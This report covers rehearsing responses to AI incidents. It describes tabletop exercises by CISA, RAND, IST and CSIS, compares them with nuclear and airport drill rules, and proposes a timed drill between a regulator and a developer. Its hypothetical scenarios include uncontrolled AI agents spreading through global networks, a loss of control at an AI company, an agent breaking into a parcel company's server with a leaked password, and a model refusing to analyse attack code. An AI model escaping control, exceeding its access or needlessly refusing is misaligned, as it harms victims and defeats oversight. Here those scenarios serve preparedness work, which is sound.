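Someone who knows the organisation's systems should write the scenario but not take part as a player. The facilitator releases new information at set times. Some of it should be wrong or incomplete, and some should make the players' response harder. A consultant Hurley interviewed likes to announce that the chief information officer is stuck in a lift. For an AI incident, the facilitator could announce that the company's usual AI model refuses to analyse the attack code, as happened to Hugging Face.

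Observers record times and decisions but do not help the participants. Afterwards, the organisers list the faults and assign each one to a named person, with a date for fixing it. Someone then repeats the part of the exercise that failed, because an untested fix may not work.

Every exercise message should be clearly labelled as an exercise. On 9 November 1979, a recorded missile-attack scenario was sent outside the North American air-defence headquarters by mistake, and fighter aircraft took off. Built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* warns that AI tools could repeat this mistake. One assistant might summarise an invented report without its label, and a second might treat the summary as fact. Organisations that use language models to sort their alerts should check that the models keep the label.

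### Exercises that tested real arrangements

CISA ran the US government's first AI incident exercise with the private sector in June 2024. More than 50 experts spent four hours at a Microsoft site in Virginia working through a simulated attack on an AI-enabled system. They came from the FBI, the NSA and other agencies, and from companies including OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services. They discussed how their organisations would share information and work together. In a second exercise, CISA tested a draft of its collaboration playbook with AI companies and infrastructure operators.

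These exercises apparently came closest to testing a real chain of contacts for an AI incident, but outsiders cannot learn much from them. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* offers the first scenario for download and says the lessons would go into the playbook, but does not list what went wrong. The agency can publish such findings, as it did in *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), an after-action report on a national cyber exercise from the same year.

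Europe has rehearsed on a much larger scale, though not for an AI incident. On 10 and 11 June 2026, more than 5,000 people took part in Cyber Europe, which simulated attacks on rail and shipping networks. Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* reports that the exercise was the first test of the EU's reserve of private responders and of its updated crisis blueprint. Britain and Ukraine also sent representatives, according to Digital Watch's *EU tests cyber crisis response for rail and maritime networks*. The same people and contacts would be useful if an AI agent broke into a railway's computers, but the exercise could not show whether they would know which AI developer to call or what to ask.

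In a NATO exercise on simultaneous cyber, physical and information attacks, some participants were in Poland and others joined from their home countries, and they had difficulty coordinating across time zones. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) quotes an observation that ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other". Responders to an AI incident could easily have the same trouble with time zones if, for example, the developer is in California and the victim is in Australia.

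Companies rehearse too, but publish little about it. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that teams there work through a range of scenarios in "preparedness exercises". Curi also reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies are privately planning for the political backlash after a catastrophe, mainly by trying to educate members of Congress. Anthropic declined to comment. This political planning may shape later laws, but it won't help the engineer on duty stop an AI agent during an incident.

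In October, the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were examining how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The two bodies could hold a short exercise now to test the new procedure while it is still easy to change.

### Exercises that taught or explored

In most published AI exercises, participants play roles other than their real jobs. These exercises can teach officials about a problem and suggest what a plan should cover, but they can't show whether a real chain of command works.

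In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, ran a role-play at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. Participants played US agencies and foreign governments receiving ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes one participant, Peter Huang, as saying that "there is nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such events. After IST held another exercise in June, its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* claimed that the two exercises showed monitoring and response lagging behind the capabilities of AI models. The role-plays can only show that the players thought so, since nobody was operating a real monitoring system, though the claim may well be true.

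RAND has run the longest series of exercises. Its Robot Insurgency scenario, published in 2025, took two hours and needed no preparation, so RAND could repeat it four times with 10 to 16 players each. Players acted as the president's national security team during a huge cyberattack. About a week into the attack in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. RAND reports that players wanted faster technical analysis, backup systems for infrastructure, and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. That judgment depends heavily on the scenario, in which the agents had spread through the world's networks before anyone identified them.

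Between June 2025 and April 2026, former officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers played another scenario seven times. In it, China stirred up American anger about AI and job losses, then physically attacked AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign interference in time to respond. RAND also found that state and local officials might have to act first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

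RAND's three European exercises, published in July 2026 with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila, had more senior players. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 officials played Cabinet members responding to cyberattacks by criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model. The government had publicly backed FlowGPT's developer, so acting against it meant admitting a failure. In the second half, an equally capable open-weight model appeared and the government lost its leverage. RAND reports that officials could not decide what to protect first because nobody had assessed how exposed essential systems were. The officials found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than broad public warnings. As policymakers, the players may apply these lessons at work, but none of the exercises tested whether an actual Cabinet could meet and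 decide in time.

Legislators have also taken part in exercises. On 21 July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, held one in which members of two House committees played the US government in a crisis over Taiwan, against an AI agent playing Beijing. CSIS's *Red Kraken* explains that the agent had been trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations. Members of Congress would not command the response to a real crisis, but they vote on the powers and money for it.

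In-Q-Tel offers a 60-minute session for organisations that use AI. In Brennen's example, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos while governments are relying on it to judge whether a video with grave consequences is real. No attacker is involved, so security staff have to think about an incident their usual procedures may not cover.

### What nuclear plants and airports must do

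Nuclear plants and airports have to rehearse their response to emergencies. Every two years, each US nuclear plant must test its emergency plan in an exercise that also involves state and local authorities. Federal inspectors assess both the plant and the authorities. The plant must correct any weaknesses, and regulators can order another exercise if the first did not test the plan properly. Scenarios have to vary so that staff can't just learn the expected answers.

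International standards require airports to hold a full-scale emergency exercise at least every two years, or every three if they run a series of smaller tests in between. Airline pilots regularly practise engine failures in simulators. Duty engineers at AI companies could benefit from similar practice, since decisions like the one on 27 June fall to whoever is on shift.

AI law has no requirement as strict. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to describe their response plans but not to rehearse them. Hurley notes that payment-card and US health-data rules already require some companies that use AI to test their general response plans. The Future Society recommends that major developers and deployers demonstrate their ability to respond before they release any high-risk system.

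When exercises are compulsory, a company can end up repeating a familiar scenario for an inspector. The nuclear rules reduce this risk by requiring new scenarios and correction of the weaknesses that exercises reveal, and an AI law could copy both requirements. A regulator could also make some test calls without warning. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so inspecting their exercises would not take a large staff. Requiring a full simulation from every business that uses a chatbot would make less sense.

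### Whether exercises improve real responses

The best evidence on exercises concerns the debrief afterwards, in which people discuss what they did and what to change. In 2013 the psychologists Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples from studies of debriefs and found that those who held them performed about 25% better on average than those who did not. Much of this research took place in training and simulations, so the gain in a real emergency could be smaller. Even so, if time runs short, it is better to shorten the scenario than to cut the debrief.

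Evidence from real disasters is harder to interpret. When a United Airlines jet crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989, 184 of the 296 people on board survived. Local emergency services had rehearsed an airliner crash two years earlier, which probably helped. But the crew had also flown the crippled aircraft with great skill, hospitals were changing shifts so had extra staff, and a National Guard unit was on duty at the airport. Organisations that rehearse often may also have more money and better staff, so it is hard to measure the effect of the exercises alone.

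Exercises can also reveal weaknesses that nobody fixes. In 2016 Britain simulated an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus and concluded that it was not prepared for a severe one. It had still not fully carried out many of the exercise's recommendations when COVID-19 arrived.

OpenAI took part in CISA's exercise in June 2024 but mishandled an alert two years later. This suggests that a discussion among security leaders won't train the people who receive the alerts. It doesn't show that the exercise was useless, since the exercise dealt with an attack on an AI system and probably didn't include the staff who were on call at OpenAI in 2026.

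AI companies could produce better evidence. A large developer could give regular drills to a randomly chosen half of its on-call engineers, then send all of them a realistic test alert and compare how the two groups respond. This would cost little, and the result would be useful to other developers.

### A half-day exercise for a regulator and a developer

Suppose a developer sells AI agents that order supplies for 3,000 customers, including 40 hospitals. The regulator can demand records and require the developer to withdraw the model. The developer and the regulator want to find out how quickly people with authority on both sides can reach each other and agree on what to do.

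The duty engineer, the executive who can stop the service, the regulator's duty officer and both legal teams play themselves. Other staff play everyone else. Players use their normal phones and begin every call with the word "exercise". Engineers work on a copy of the service with dummy agents, so the exercise doesn't disrupt real hospital deliveries.

| Time | New information | Decision it forces | What observers record |
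|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | An agent has used a leaked password to enter a parcel company's server | Whether to freeze the agent, and whom to call | Minutes until someone who can stop the whole service answers |
| 09:35 | The parcel company rings the regulator, without knowing who the intruder is | Whether to treat it as ordinary hacking or look for an AI developer | Minutes until the duty officer gets the message, and until both sides realise they have the same incident |
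| 10:15 | Two more customers' agents enter the server | Whether to stop every agent or only block access to outside systems | Minutes until the order, dummy agents still running afterwards, hospitals affected |
| 11:00 | A news site blames a foreign government | What to say before the investigation is finished | Minutes until the first statement, and any contradictions between the two organisations |
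| 11:40 | The developer wants to restart, but 50 minutes of logs are missing | Whether to allow it, and on what evidence | Who decides, under which legal power, and whether the missing records turn up |

The players stop at 12:15 and spend 45 minutes on the debrief.

Before the exercise, the organisers set a target of 15 minutes for the first measure and secretly asked the executive not to answer. The engineer freezes the agent at 09:06 and calls the executive, then the deputy on the contact list, who left the company in the spring. At 09:41 the engineer reaches another manager who can stop the service. A voicemail does not count, so the result is 41 minutes. The parcel company's message doesn't reach the regulator's duty officer until 10:05. The duty officer has no direct number for the developer, and the two don't make contact until 10:30.

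The written findings name one person to correct the contact list and another to exchange direct numbers, both within a week. A month later, an observer sends the duty engineer a test alert on a Sunday evening and times the response again.

If observers reward only speed, players will learn to shut everything down at the first alarm. The next exercise should include a false alarm, such as an alert about two agents that turn out to have permission to use the server. The regulator should also promise beforehand not to fine the developer for faults the exercise reveals, provided the developer repairs them on time. Otherwise the developer's lawyers will want a scenario that the developer is sure to pass.
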